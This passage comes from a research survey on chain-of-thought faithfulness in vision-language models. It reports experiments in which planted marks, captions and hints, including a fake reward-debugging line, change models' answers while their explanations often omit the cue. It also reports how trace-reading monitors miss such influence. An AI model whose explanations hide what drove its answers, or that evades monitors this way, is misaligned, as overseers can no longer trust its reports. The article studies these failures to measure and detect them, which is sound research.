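| Resisted, mentioned no cue | 3 | 1 |

Targeted errors rose from 44 to 49, while silent failures fell from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%). Someone who tracked only silent failures might have concluded that the model had become safer to use, even though it was now wrong on all but one of the scenes.

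The fall in silent failures is much more certain than the rise in errors. The 95% confidence interval is 56 to 80 percentage points for the fall and 2 to 18 for the rise, and the interval for the rise includes zero after a correction for all 24 comparisons in the study. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also chose this comparison as their main one in retrospect. But their argument depends only on the model mentioning cues far more often without making fewer errors.

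The next table gives the same comparison for all four models. Each cell shows the count with the mark alone, then with the mark and text.

| Task | Model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5 9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5 8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
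| COCO | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| COCO | Qwen3.5 9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| COCO | InternVL3.5 8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| COCO | Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Errors rose in every row, and silent failures fell in only three. On the photographs, silent failures rose for all four models. The extra text makes the endorsement both stronger and easier to mention, and the larger effect varies by model and task. Qwen3.5 did best with the mark alone. It mentioned the mark in 32 of its 48 polygon scenes and resisted it in 26 of those. With the text added, it mentioned a cue every time and followed the endorsement half the time.

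Rahimiakbar and colleagues also checked whether mentioning a cue was linked to resisting it within each condition. In 11 of 12 summaries, resistance was lower when the explanation mentioned the cue. This evidence is weak because leaving out a single model reversed the direction of the link in six of the 12.

Qwen2.5-VL's reliance on the marks is clearest in the full set of 100 polygon scenes, where it answered 50 correctly without a cue, 91 with a mark on the right answer and 4 with a mark on a wrong one. Attributing the written suggestion to "an earlier annotator" and adding a warning that it might be incorrect left targeted errors unchanged at 43 of 49, but silent failures fell from 39 to 5.

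### Which cue the explanation mentions

With both cues present, 43 of Qwen2.5-VL's 49 wrong explanations mentioned at least one cue, but only eight mentioned the mark. Of the 49, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the mark, five both and six neither. The combined count therefore overstates how often the model disclosed the mark.

The omission might be justified in some of these cases. The mark alone had misled the model on 44 of the 50 scenes, but once the text supported the same colour, the text alone may have determined the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't ask the model whether it could identify the mark, so they can't tell whether it failed to notice the mark or noticed it and left it out.

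These counts come from another language model's labels for the explanations. Two people checked a sample of 100 responses, and the automatic labels matched their agreed labels in 112 of 113 judgments, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

### Asking for the evidence first

A structured prompt for marked images has the model list and describe the objects before it answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a similar method, which they call evidence-first prompting, in which they ask the model to give the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. They compared it with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning.

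On 40 polygon scenes with both cues, the new prompt cut Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures from six to none, so every explanation for a wrong answer now mentioned a cue. The number of targeted errors stayed at 39.

On 65 of the recoloured photographs, the prompt raised targeted errors from 83.1% to 95.4% (confidence interval for the increase: 4.6 to 21.5 points). Although the prompt explicitly asked the model to acknowledge cues, only two of the wrong explanations mentioned one, compared with at least seven under the ordinary prompt.

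Targeted errors increased in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in two and decreased in three. Silent failures increased in five, stayed the same in three and decreased in four. Asking a model to describe the evidence therefore doesn't reliably protect against a misleading mark, at least in small models. The prompt combined this request with a request for acknowledgment, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A structured prompt for detector marks also has the model go through every marked object, which might better direct its attention to the right region.

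### Commercial models

Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran the test with both cues on the commercial models GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The table again includes only questions that the model answered correctly without cues.

| Model | Task | Questions | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | BLINK | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT | Polygons | 34 | 12 | 6 |
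| GPT | COCO | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | BLINK | 21 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude | Polygons | 36 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude | COCO | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini | Polygons | 42 | 20 | 0 |

GPT and Claude hardly ever followed the cues on the recoloured photographs, but the small open models often did. On BLINK, both GPT and Claude abandoned nearly all their correct answers. Claude usually mentioned a cue when this happened, and GPT never did. GPT did mention a cue in half of its errors on the polygon task, so disclosure also varied with the task.

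These numbers are too small to rank the companies' models, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues don't try to. The test procedures differed between runs, and the model names don't identify fixed versions. None of the three is its developer's strongest model, and the strongest ones may do better. Still, the runs show that silent errors aren't confined to small open models.

### Reading the endorsed answer from inside the model

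A silent failure raises the question of what the model's internal state contains when the explanation mentions no cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues examined this with Patchscopes, a technique that copies a vector from one run of a model into another:

1. The model processes a polygon scene with a misleading mark. The researchers save the internal vector at the point just before it names its option.
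2. They insert this vector into a separate run of the same model on a text-only prompt, which contains neither the image nor the explanation.
3. They measure how much probability the model now gives to the option that the mark endorsed.
4. They repeat the procedure with a vector from the same scene without the mark, and compare.

Across 30 scenes per model, the vector from the marked scene raised the probability of the endorsed option by 38.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL, 48.5 in InternVL3.5 and 8.3 in Qwen3.5. The probability also rose on 13 scenes where Qwen2.5-VL switched its answer without mentioning the mark, from an average of 20.7% to 46.5%. On four scenes where it mentioned the mark, the average rose from 9.0% to 73.5%.

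The vector was taken just before the model answered, so its preference for the endorsed answer is unsurprising, and the model's ordinary answer probabilities shifted by similar amounts. The vector might encode only "C", not why the model chose C. For Qwen3.5, transferring the vector did not clearly do better than no transfer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues therefore say that the test doesn't establish that the model was aware of the mark, or that the transferred information produced the original answer.

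### When nobody knows which cue to look for

Unlike ordinary readers, the person or model that reads the trace in all these experiments has information about what the researchers planted. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this information matters.

The experiments used versions of MathVerse geometry problems with the whole question inside the image. The only substantial text outside the image was a planted hint, so a model that moved towards the hinted answer must have relied on that text over the picture. One hint was an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, another was the user's own guess, and a third was a claim that the model had bribed a staff member for the solution. A fourth was a fake line of debugging output showing which answer would earn a reward.

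They sampled ten replies per problem with the hint and ten without, and kept the problems that a model got right more than half the time without it. The effect of a hint is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

All the hints except the debugging line consistently moved the four models towards the wrong answer, and the professor had more influence than the user.

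Two monitors then read the traces, both using the same vision-language model but with different instructions. The hint monitor was given the hint and judged whether it had influenced the answer. The modality monitor judged whether the answer relied on the image, without being told about the hint.

For the two ordinary models, the modality monitor tended to do better. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55 degrees, noted that this was not among the options, and chose 90 degrees, the answer given in the hint. The hint monitor found that the hint had played no role, because the model never mentioned it. The modality monitor detected that the answer didn't follow from the observations.

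The two reasoning models showed the reverse result. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly worked out the length of a tangent, checked it by another method, and then gave the professor's wrong answer because the professor had said so. The hint monitor detected this easily, but the modality monitor classed the answer as grounded in the image because nearly all of the long trace discussed the diagram.

A human reader could make the same mistake, because pages of accurate geometry look like evidence that the geometry determined the answer, even when the model overrides it in a single sentence near the end. A smaller check with GPT-5.4 mini as the modality monitor gave similar scores, so the difficulty is probably not just a weakness of the original monitor.

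Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also moved the hints from the text into the image. Most had about the same effect in either place, but the debugging line, which was usually too subtle to work as text, changed answers when it appeared in the image. A similarly subtle hint behaved the same way in a test on one model, while a more explicit version worked in both places. If this holds more widely, small features of an image can influence a model even when their written equivalents would not.

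Written captions can mislead models too. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) put false captions before questions about spatial relations, and accuracy dropped substantially in five open reasoning models. It recovered somewhat when the caption ended by admitting that it might be wrong. Such a warning did not reduce errors in the polygon scenes, so its value seems to depend on the setting. Commercial models were more robust and often acknowledged that the caption was misleading. When the open models answered correctly, they had often ignored the caption, so an explanation that doesn't mention a cue can be harmless.

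### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can omit a cue and still be faithful in what it includes. Their objection also applies to these experiments, and it is most convincing when the cue changes the written reasoning and that reasoning then produces the answer.

One of their examples comes from a text-only model asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. The model at first reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed". After a hint is added to the prompt's metadata, it writes that the path must be unobstructed and answers "open". The model never mentions the hint in its trace, but its new and worse argument does lead to the new answer.

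To measure how often a cue works through the written reasoning, they separate two effects. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, c the trace written without the hint, and c_h the trace written with it. The function p gives the probability of the hinted answer for a given question and trace:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, Zaman and Srivastava added the hint but kept the original trace. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the trace it had produced. They averaged both effects over many questions. The indirect effect was often clearly above zero, even for traces that never mentioned the hint. It was generally larger than the direct effect when the hint was a black square next to an option, which was the most mark-like cue they used.

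Something similar could explain the 40 silent failures on the polygon scenes. The mark may have led Qwen2.5-VL to represent the purple polygon as red internally, in which case "the polygon is red" would be a faithful report of a mistaken perception. Or the model may have picked the marked option and then written a colour to match. The answers and explanations would look the same in both cases, and the Patchscopes test doesn't distinguish between the two because it measures support for an answer, not the perceived colour.

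Other results are harder to reconcile with the objection. If lack of space were the reason for omitting a cue, Qwen2.5-VL should have tended to omit the text as well, but 40 of its 49 wrong explanations mentioned the text and only eight mentioned the mark. The models evidently select what to mention and tend to leave out the marks. The reversals that Balasubramanian and colleagues found also count against the objection. When a trace contains an argument that the door is closer but the answer is the refrigerator, the cue can't have influenced the answer through that argument.

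Repeated sampling would be a useful test for the experiments with marks on images, none of which checked whether a model that omits the mark once would mention it in one of 16 attempts. In Zaman and Srivastava's text-only tests, extra attempts rarely produced a mention of the black squares, except in one larger reasoning model.

Even if the objection is correct, a trace that omits a stray mark does not help a reader tell whether the mark affected the answer, however accurately it describes the rest of the model's reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests usefully measure whether a model reports a known influence, but they object to calling this faithfulness. Read only as tests of reporting, the experiments with images still show that models often fail to report the influence of marks.

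### From endorsements to labels

The error rates in these experiments can't serve as estimates for ordinary detector marks, because the two kinds of mark have different purposes. A star next to the wrong answer is a hint to choose that answer, and a model can ignore it without losing anything useful. A detector's number on a cup only identifies the cup, and the model needs such numbers to use the marked image as intended.

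Labels can still affect answers for reasons unrelated to the question. The markers tested by Feng and colleagues did not favor any answer, but each of the nine models had at least one marker style that changed its accuracy by a statistically significant amount. On one set of depth questions, InternVL3-8B scored 76.5% with round markers and 63.5% with square ones. Even differences in image compression that people can't see changed the models' ranking. Feng and colleagues did not examine whether the models' explanations mentioned marker shape. It seems unlikely that they would, since explanations almost never mentioned the thick boxes.

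The thick box best connects the two kinds of mark, because it is an ordinary label with one irrelevant feature changed. A drawing program could accidentally introduce such features by drawing thicker outlines around large objects, giving one object a much brighter colour, or placing one number more prominently than the rest. When the answer has to be a number on the image, as in the question about the cup, every mark is also an answer option, and anything that makes one mark stand out could work as a hint that it is the right answer.

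Detector errors can have the same effect. If the detector misses one cup, the number on the other cup becomes the obvious answer. If a program writes the wrong class name on the phone or mislabels an arrow "left of", the marked image contains a misleading hint that nobody planted. A reader who sees only the trace could not tell where the model got the idea.

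## Experiments that alter the marks, crops or text during reasoning

Interventions test whether the model used what its trace contains, whereas planted cues reveal what the trace leaves out. Suppose a model writes that object 1 is to the left of the laptop and then answers 1. If that comparison produced the answer, editing the trace to put object 1 on the right should change the answer. If the model still answers 1, the comparison may have had no influence.

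Both an unchanged answer and a changed one can mislead. The answer may stay the same after an edit because the model can get the same information elsewhere, such as from the original photograph. It may change only because the edited sentence names another option and the model copies it. How much these experiments prove depends largely on how well they rule out these two explanations.

### Moving the crop and changing the text

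Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that can zoom in as they reason. As with VisCoT, a program crops the region the model chooses and adds the crop to the model's context. The setup has no detector or numbers, so it resembles a detector-marked prompt only in that the trace points to a region.

They separated the influence of the text (T) and the crops (V) on the answer (A):

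Textual Effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

Visual Effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T]

E is the average over all questions, and "do" marks the part that the researchers altered while leaving the other part unchanged. A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each effect is the accuracy after the edit minus the accuracy before it.

A program corrupted crops by moving and resizing the box at random until it had almost no overlap with the original. GPT-4o corrupted the text by inserting a single mistake and repeating it wherever the same fact came up. For example, if the question asked for a cart's colour and the trace called it green, the edited trace might call it black throughout. GPT-4o was instructed to choose the false value from the wrong answer options.

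The questions came from V* Bench, which covers small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which has even larger images. The table gives accuracy (%) without edits and the two effects in percentage points.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy without edits | Textual Effect | Visual Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V* Bench | DeepEyes | 89.00 | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| V* Bench | Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43 | −8.20 | −1.64 |
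| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | 76.25 | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | 76.06 | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | 70.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | 73.72 | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six textual effects are statistically significant, and none of the visual effects is. On the 191 questions of V* Bench, DeepEyes lost a net 25 right answers when the text was wrong and two when the crops were wrong. Replacing the crops with random noise made just as little difference (−0.52 points for DeepEyes and +0.55 for Pixel-Reasoner). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces and rely on the text.

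The text also had limited influence. DeepEyes still answered about 76% of the V* Bench questions correctly when given a trace that supported a wrong option. Both effects measure only net changes in accuracy. If an edit makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the effect is zero, and a switch between two wrong answers isn't counted.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the original crops. They called a crop relevant if it supported the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crop alone. On V* Bench, DeepEyes's crops were relevant in 50.0% of cases and sufficient in 59.4%, compared with 26.2% and 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's about 90% of the time, but people judged crops relevant more often, especially for Pixel-Reasoner (37.2%).

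The averages combine two types of question with very different results. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for 85.4% of questions about one object, but for only 19.4% of questions about how two objects were arranged. This is unsurprising because the crops covered less than 1% of the image on average and would often have contained only one of the two objects. Yet DeepEyes answered 86.8% of the arrangement questions correctly. Apart from lucky guesses, most of those answers must have used information from outside the crop.

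### Ignored or merely redundant

The model most likely gets that information from the original photograph, which stays in its context throughout. This is the main objection to the conclusion that the models ignore visual evidence, because a bad crop removes nothing if the full image already contains what the model needs. A person who had seen the whole photograph would also disregard a close-up of the wrong corner, and that wouldn't mean they were ignoring the photograph.

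The text can also make a crop redundant. Liu and colleagues replaced the crops but left the text unchanged, and a sentence like "the cart looks green, but I will zoom in to check" already contains the answer. In 18 vision-language models, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found "answer inertia", a tendency for later reasoning to reinforce an early answer. A crop that arrives after the model has settled on an answer may therefore be unlikely to change it.

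On the single-object questions, most of DeepEyes's original crops were good, yet replacing them lowered the score by only 0.87 points. Poor crops therefore can't fully explain the small visual effect, at least on these questions. They could fully explain it on HR-Bench 8K, where GPT-4o judged only 25.8% of DeepEyes's crops and 34.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's sufficient, so the experiment mostly replaced one unhelpful crop with another.

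Crops matter in some models, as Shao and colleagues found with VisCoT. Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose more useful crops, and their test showed a significant visual effect for that model on V* Bench, so the test can detect some dependence on crops.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tests whether models notice when an image is replaced during reasoning. It uses 800 pairs of images that look similar but differ in meaning, taken from sets of mathematical and academic questions. After the model has reasoned about one image, the researchers swap in the other. Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL overwhelmingly missed the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. A model that returned to the full image before answering should have noticed the change, so a late return is less likely as an explanation, although the photographs in V* Bench are quite different from diagrams. The result fits better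 with a model that takes what it needs from the image early and then works from its own text.

Whether the model ignored the crop or had no need for it, the crop was not necessary for the answer. But a sentence in the trace like "the enlarged view confirms that the cart is green" is a false account of what happened if the model ignored the crop, whereas it may accurately describe a second look that changed nothing if the crop was redundant.

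The comparison between text and crops is also uneven. The altered text gave the model false information that matched a wrong option, while the moved crop usually showed an unrelated part of the photograph, which supported no particular option. A crop in which the cart had been repainted black would be a fairer counterpart. Liu and colleagues call their analysis a diagnostic probe and not strict causal identification, and this mismatch is a good reason for that caution.

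Numbered marks can also be redundant. If an experimenter swaps the numbers on the two cups, both cups remain visible, so a model can still answer a question about colour or position without the numbers. The swap changes only which number labels which cup, so a model that used the marks should report a different number for the same cup.

### Correct and corrupted marks

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of marks drawn during reasoning. It comes from a different group than the one that trained SoM-LLaVA. Its benchmark has 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. Of these, 600 are structured two-dimensional problems such as geometry and circuit diagrams, 200 are about computer-generated 3D scenes, and 400 are about real-world situations.

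To exclude problems that a model could solve without seeing the picture, the researchers had one model describe each image in detail and a second model answer the question from that description alone. They dropped a problem if the second model was right in at least three of five attempts. They also removed the answer options from most questions, which makes guessing harder.

Each model then worked on every problem in four settings:

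- **Text only:** The model reasons in writing about the original image.
- **Planned marks:** The model may write instructions for marks, such as an outline around a particular bus, but no program draws them.
- **Drawn marks:** A separate image editor carries out the instructions and returns the marked image before the model continues.
- **Corrupted marks:** The procedure is the same, but the editor returns a natural-looking image with misleading changes to important content.

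The most informative comparison is between the drawn and corrupted settings, because they use the same prompt. The table gives accuracy (%) on the 3D scenes, then on all 1,200 problems.

| Model | Problems | Text only | Planned marks | Drawn marks | Corrupted marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 3D scenes | 52.5 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 3D scenes | 63.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
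| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3D scenes | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3D scenes | 60.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | All | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | All | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | All | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

On the 3D scenes, corrupting the marks lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5.0 points, Gemini's by 13.0, Qwen's by 17.0 and o3's by 19.5. GPT-5.5's drop is ten answers and could be due to chance, but the other drops are too large for that. In one example, o3 had to count the objects in a certain relation to another object. It counted two with the correct marks and five with the corrupted ones.

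Across all the problems, the losses were much smaller, between 0.9 and 4.4 points. Gemini and Qwen did slightly better with corrupted marks on real-world problems. Marks seem to matter most when a model has to follow a chain of relations among many similar objects, which is also where numbers helped in the counting experiments by Chen, Xu and colleagues.

No setting was best for every model. GPT-5.5 and Qwen did best with text only, Gemini with planned marks, and o3 with drawn marks, although o3 got only three more answers right than with text only. Drawing sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. GPT-5.5 solved 81 of the 100 geometry problems with text only, 46 with drawn marks and 55 with corrupted ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it required a visual action in the first step even if the problem didn't need one.

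### Where the drawing process fails

To locate the problem, Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to pick out the most important visual step in each of the 4,800 traces with drawn marks and give it three scores from 0 to 1. Action relevance measures whether the model specified a useful mark. Render faithfulness measures whether the editor drew that mark as specified. Feedback uptake measures whether the later text used information from the resulting image.

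| Model | Action relevance | Render faithfulness | Feedback uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

The models' instructions for marks were nearly always sensible, but the editor often drew the marks badly. Because many marks were already inaccurate before anyone corrupted them, the measured effect of corruption is probably too small, and the results provide little evidence about how useful accurate marks would be. A program that places numbers using a detector's masks would avoid these drawing mistakes, although the detector would introduce errors of its own.

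Qwen used the returned images most, according to the judge, and had the lowest accuracy of the four models. A model can use a mark incorrectly, and one that relies on a badly drawn mark will do worse.

Two people reviewed 240 of the traces, chosen to include many difficult cases. They considered 70% to 80% of the judge's scores fully reasonable, depending on the score, and at least 92.9% partly reasonable or better. The judge had access to the correct answer and the model's final answer, which may have affected how it scored the intermediate steps.

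### Influence without improvement

Gemini's accuracy on the 3D scenes fell 13 points when the marks were corrupted, so it must have been using the returned images. Correctly drawn marks left its accuracy at 77.5%, the same as with text only, which on its own would suggest that the marks had no effect.

One explanation is that a correct mark often repeats what the model has already identified. If Gemini can find the right bus by itself, an outline around that bus adds no information. An outline around a different bus conflicts with Gemini's own result, and the model sometimes follows the outline instead.

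Marks can also help with some problems and hurt with others. Yan and colleagues compared answers to the 3D problems with planned marks and with drawn marks. When the editor drew the mark faithfully, 8.5% of answers changed from wrong to right and 8.2% from right to wrong, so the net gain was 0.3 points even though about one answer in six changed. When the drawing failed completely, 6.4% of answers improved and 15.7% got worse, so accurate drawing mainly kept answers from getting worse.

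Comparing accuracy with and without marks would miss both kinds of influence, because it measures only whether the marks improve accuracy, and a model can depend on a mark that does not help it. In a detector-marked photograph, this dependence might become visible only when the detector makes an error, such as putting a number on the wrong cup.

Corrupting the marks changed the answers of GPT-5.5, o3 and Qwen in slightly more than half of all problems and Gemini's in 32.7%. These figures are harder to interpret than the losses in accuracy because models often give different answers when they attempt a difficult open question twice. Some of the answers would therefore have changed even if the marks had not.

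The scores for feedback uptake make it possible to compare what a trace appears to use with what affects the answer. If the text is a good guide, corrupting the marks should reduce accuracy most where the original trace relied heavily on them. This happened on the 3D scenes, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points when the judge had found no uptake, 10.3 when it had found some and 15.5 when it had found clear uptake. The pattern was weak or absent in the other two groups. In real-world problems with clear uptake, accuracy was 0.7 points higher with corrupted marks. So a trace that cites a mark is better evidence that the answer depends on it in scenes full of similar objects than in everyday photographs.

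How far this applies to detector marks depends on what the editor changed, since it was told to alter key areas of the image, not just the marks. In one case it changed the shape of a prism, and in another it removed the branding from a tie. A wrong answer after such an edit shows that the model relied on the returned picture, but not necessarily on a mark. The original image also remained available, so the models could have noticed the conflict, but they often didn't.

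The edits varied in quality, too. Yan and colleagues checked 120 by hand, and 56.7% passed all five criteria, such as being plausible and leaving the rest of the image alone. In those cases accuracy fell by 8.8 points, or six answers. When they also included edits that failed one criterion, it fell by 3.2 points, or three answers. Accuracy fell in both sets, but the numbers are too small to show how much a well-made corruption would lower it.

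These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, even though one study found that answers clearly depended on altered images and the other found almost no dependence. A misplaced crop leaves out information that the model can find elsewhere, whereas a corrupted image gives it false information about the subject of the question. The models and tasks also differed, so nobody knows how DeepEyes would respond to a crop with a repainted cart.

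### When edited text simply gives the answer away

Altered text changed more answers than altered crops did. An experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, reported in the paper that introduced the misleading marks on polygons, casts doubt on whether this means the models based their answers on the written reasoning.

The researchers took 50 of the recoloured COCO photographs, each with a mark and a sentence that both pointed to the same wrong option. For each photograph, they began Qwen2.5-VL's reply with a piece of text and measured which option the model then assigned the highest probability. The mark and the misleading sentence stayed in the input throughout.

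| Text at the start of the reply | Right answers (out of 50) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| The explanation the model wrote with the misleading cues | 3 |
| The explanation it wrote without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 |
| The explanation it wrote without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Replacing a misled explanation with a sound one raised the number of right answers from 3 to 30 despite the cues (third row), but this effect seems to have come from the answer stated in the explanation rather than the reasoning. When the researchers removed the answer from the sound explanation, the remaining text had practically no effect. An answer given without any reasoning worked even better than the full explanation, and the model followed it in all 50 cases, including the 12 in which that answer was wrong.

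The simplest interpretation is that the model copied the answer it found in the text. Changing the explanation changed the answer, but the observations and comparisons in the explanation may not have had any effect. A trace could describe a photograph accurately and at length, yet influence the answer only through its last sentence.

Visual reasoning in a trace may still be useful, because the explanations without answers consisted mostly of general strategies, with some unchecked visual claims. Advice to examine the object's colour doesn't help a model that has lost that information. A specific observation that didn't name the answer might have had more effect. The texts also differed in length, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test neutral filler or explanations from other photographs.

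The complete set of comparisons was run for only one model and one task. Replacing the misled explanation with a sound one increased the number of correct answers in nine of 12 comparisons with open models and left it unchanged in the other three. With commercial models, it helped in six of seven cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 20 to 31 correct answers on 47 polygon scenes, but GPT-6 Luna, the exception, fell from 17 to 11 on 46. Without the bare-answer test, the results don't show how much of these changes came from copying.

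The same doubt applies to the textual effects that Liu and colleagues measured. They instructed GPT-4o to make each mistake support a wrong answer option, so the edited text usually contained an alternative answer for the model to copy. DeepEyes lost 13 points, which shows that the text affected its answers, but not that it reasoned from the text. Copying is a less likely explanation in the algebra problem from Lanham and colleagues, because the inserted mistake did not lead to any of the answer options.

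Editing the reasoning text is difficult in detector-marked prompts because the steps and the answer use the same numbers. Changing "Object 1 is to the left of the laptop" to "Object 3 is to the left of the laptop" alters a perception step, but it also comes close to stating that the answer is 3. A better edit would change "Object 1 is a cup" to "Object 1 is a bowl". This edit doesn't name a new answer, so the model would have to work out the consequence itself.

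### Empty and misleading reasoning

Zhao and colleagues, whose false captions lowered the accuracy of five open reasoning models, also interfered with the reasoning itself. Their developers built all five models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason in writing.

One test replaced the reasoning with a filler remark that the final answer was coming next. If the models needed the written steps, accuracy should have fallen. Across five models and five sets of spatial questions, it fell in 12 of the 25 combinations, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 2.3 points. The largest gain was 6.2 points, on questions that require several spatial steps, where one would expect written reasoning to help most.

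Without the written reasoning, the models were less certain, spreading their probability over more possible answers in every case that Zhao and colleagues report. The reasoning had apparently made the models more confident in their answers but not, on the whole, more accurate.

In the other test, the reasoning began with a false statement that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, and the model had to continue from there. This time accuracy fell substantially. It recovered somewhat when the false statement ended with the words "But I think", which gave the model a chance to change course. True statements raised accuracy, and adding doubt after them lowered it.

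The two tests show the same pattern as the experiments on images. The models did well when reasoning was missing, because they could answer directly from the picture, but false reasoning often misled them. Similarly, when Lyu, Shi and Wang started a trace with a false observation, the models recovered only half the time. As with the edited text in other studies, the false statements strongly suggested an answer, so the models may have adopted the suggestion without reasoning from it.

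Some models answered correctly despite the false start. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whether each trace's conclusion matched the final answer, and many of the correct answers came after traces that had concluded something else. The models that best withstood the false statements also contradicted themselves most often, even when nobody had tampered with their reasoning.

Such an answer can't have come from the stated argument alone, and the same is true of the reversals that Balasubramanian and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues define "faithfulness" as agreement between the trace and the answer, and point out that this is weaker than the usual definition. A model could easily pick its answer first and then write a trace to match.

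Commercial models had the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Their traces agreed with their answers more often, and they occasionally corrected a false statement. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem comes from the open models' training rather than from the task.

### Removing what the explanation mentions

Other experiments change the photograph and leave the trace alone. If a model's explanation gives a laptop as the reason for its answer, the experimenter can erase the laptop and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the laptop may not have been the reason. A faithful explanation of the original answer should also mention any object whose removal changes that answer.

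Menzat, Süss and colleagues developed tests of this type in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (Findings of EMNLP 2026). Rahimiakbar and colleagues describe the work as comparing explanations and predictions after removing visual evidence.

A thesis by one of its co-authors, *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (Süss, 2026), uses a closely related method. Süss used a program to remove objects from photographs and tested seven models on SNLI-VE, where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The explanations were generally faithful by this measure, but some were unfaithful in every evaluation.

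Explanations that a model wrote after its answer were more faithful than those it wrote first. This is a problem for chain-of-thought prompting, which puts the explanation first to guide the answer. The result may depend on the task. Whether a picture supports a sentence often depends on one or two prominent objects, and a short explanation written after the answer is likely to mention them. The result may not hold for questions that require several comparisons.

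*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) uses a program to extract the visual concepts that an explanation mentions and an image generator to alter each of them in the photograph. A language model then compares the old and new answers and explanations and calculates a consistency score. On 120 questions that combine a picture with general knowledge, the method revealed substantial gaps in faithfulness in several models.

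The less favourable results from this method do not necessarily conflict with those from the thesis, because the two use different questions and edits. One approach starts with the image, removing an object and looking for it in the explanation, which tests for omissions. The other starts with the explanation, altering a concept it cites to test whether the model needed that concept. Redundancy is again a problem for the second test. In a kitchen with both a stove and a refrigerator, a model may recognise the room by the stove but still call it a kitchen after the stove is removed.

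Both kinds of test assess the explanation as a whole, but a trace about marked objects contains a series of separate claims. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that would suit such traces well. It hides one annotated region at a time and compares the new trace with the original step by step. Some models kept the structure of their reasoning but made up the missing evidence. Others stayed close to the visible evidence, but their reasoning broke down when a region was hidden.

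A detector-marked image already has the masks needed for this test. An experimenter could paint over everything inside mask 3, leave the number in place and ask the question again. If the model still wrote that object 3 was a white cup, that description could not have come from the cup's pixels.

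## Measurements inside the model

When a bad crop leaves an answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the crop or not needed it. These explanations are hard to distinguish by changing only the input and the text. Researchers can also inspect and alter the calculations between the image and the answer if they use an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

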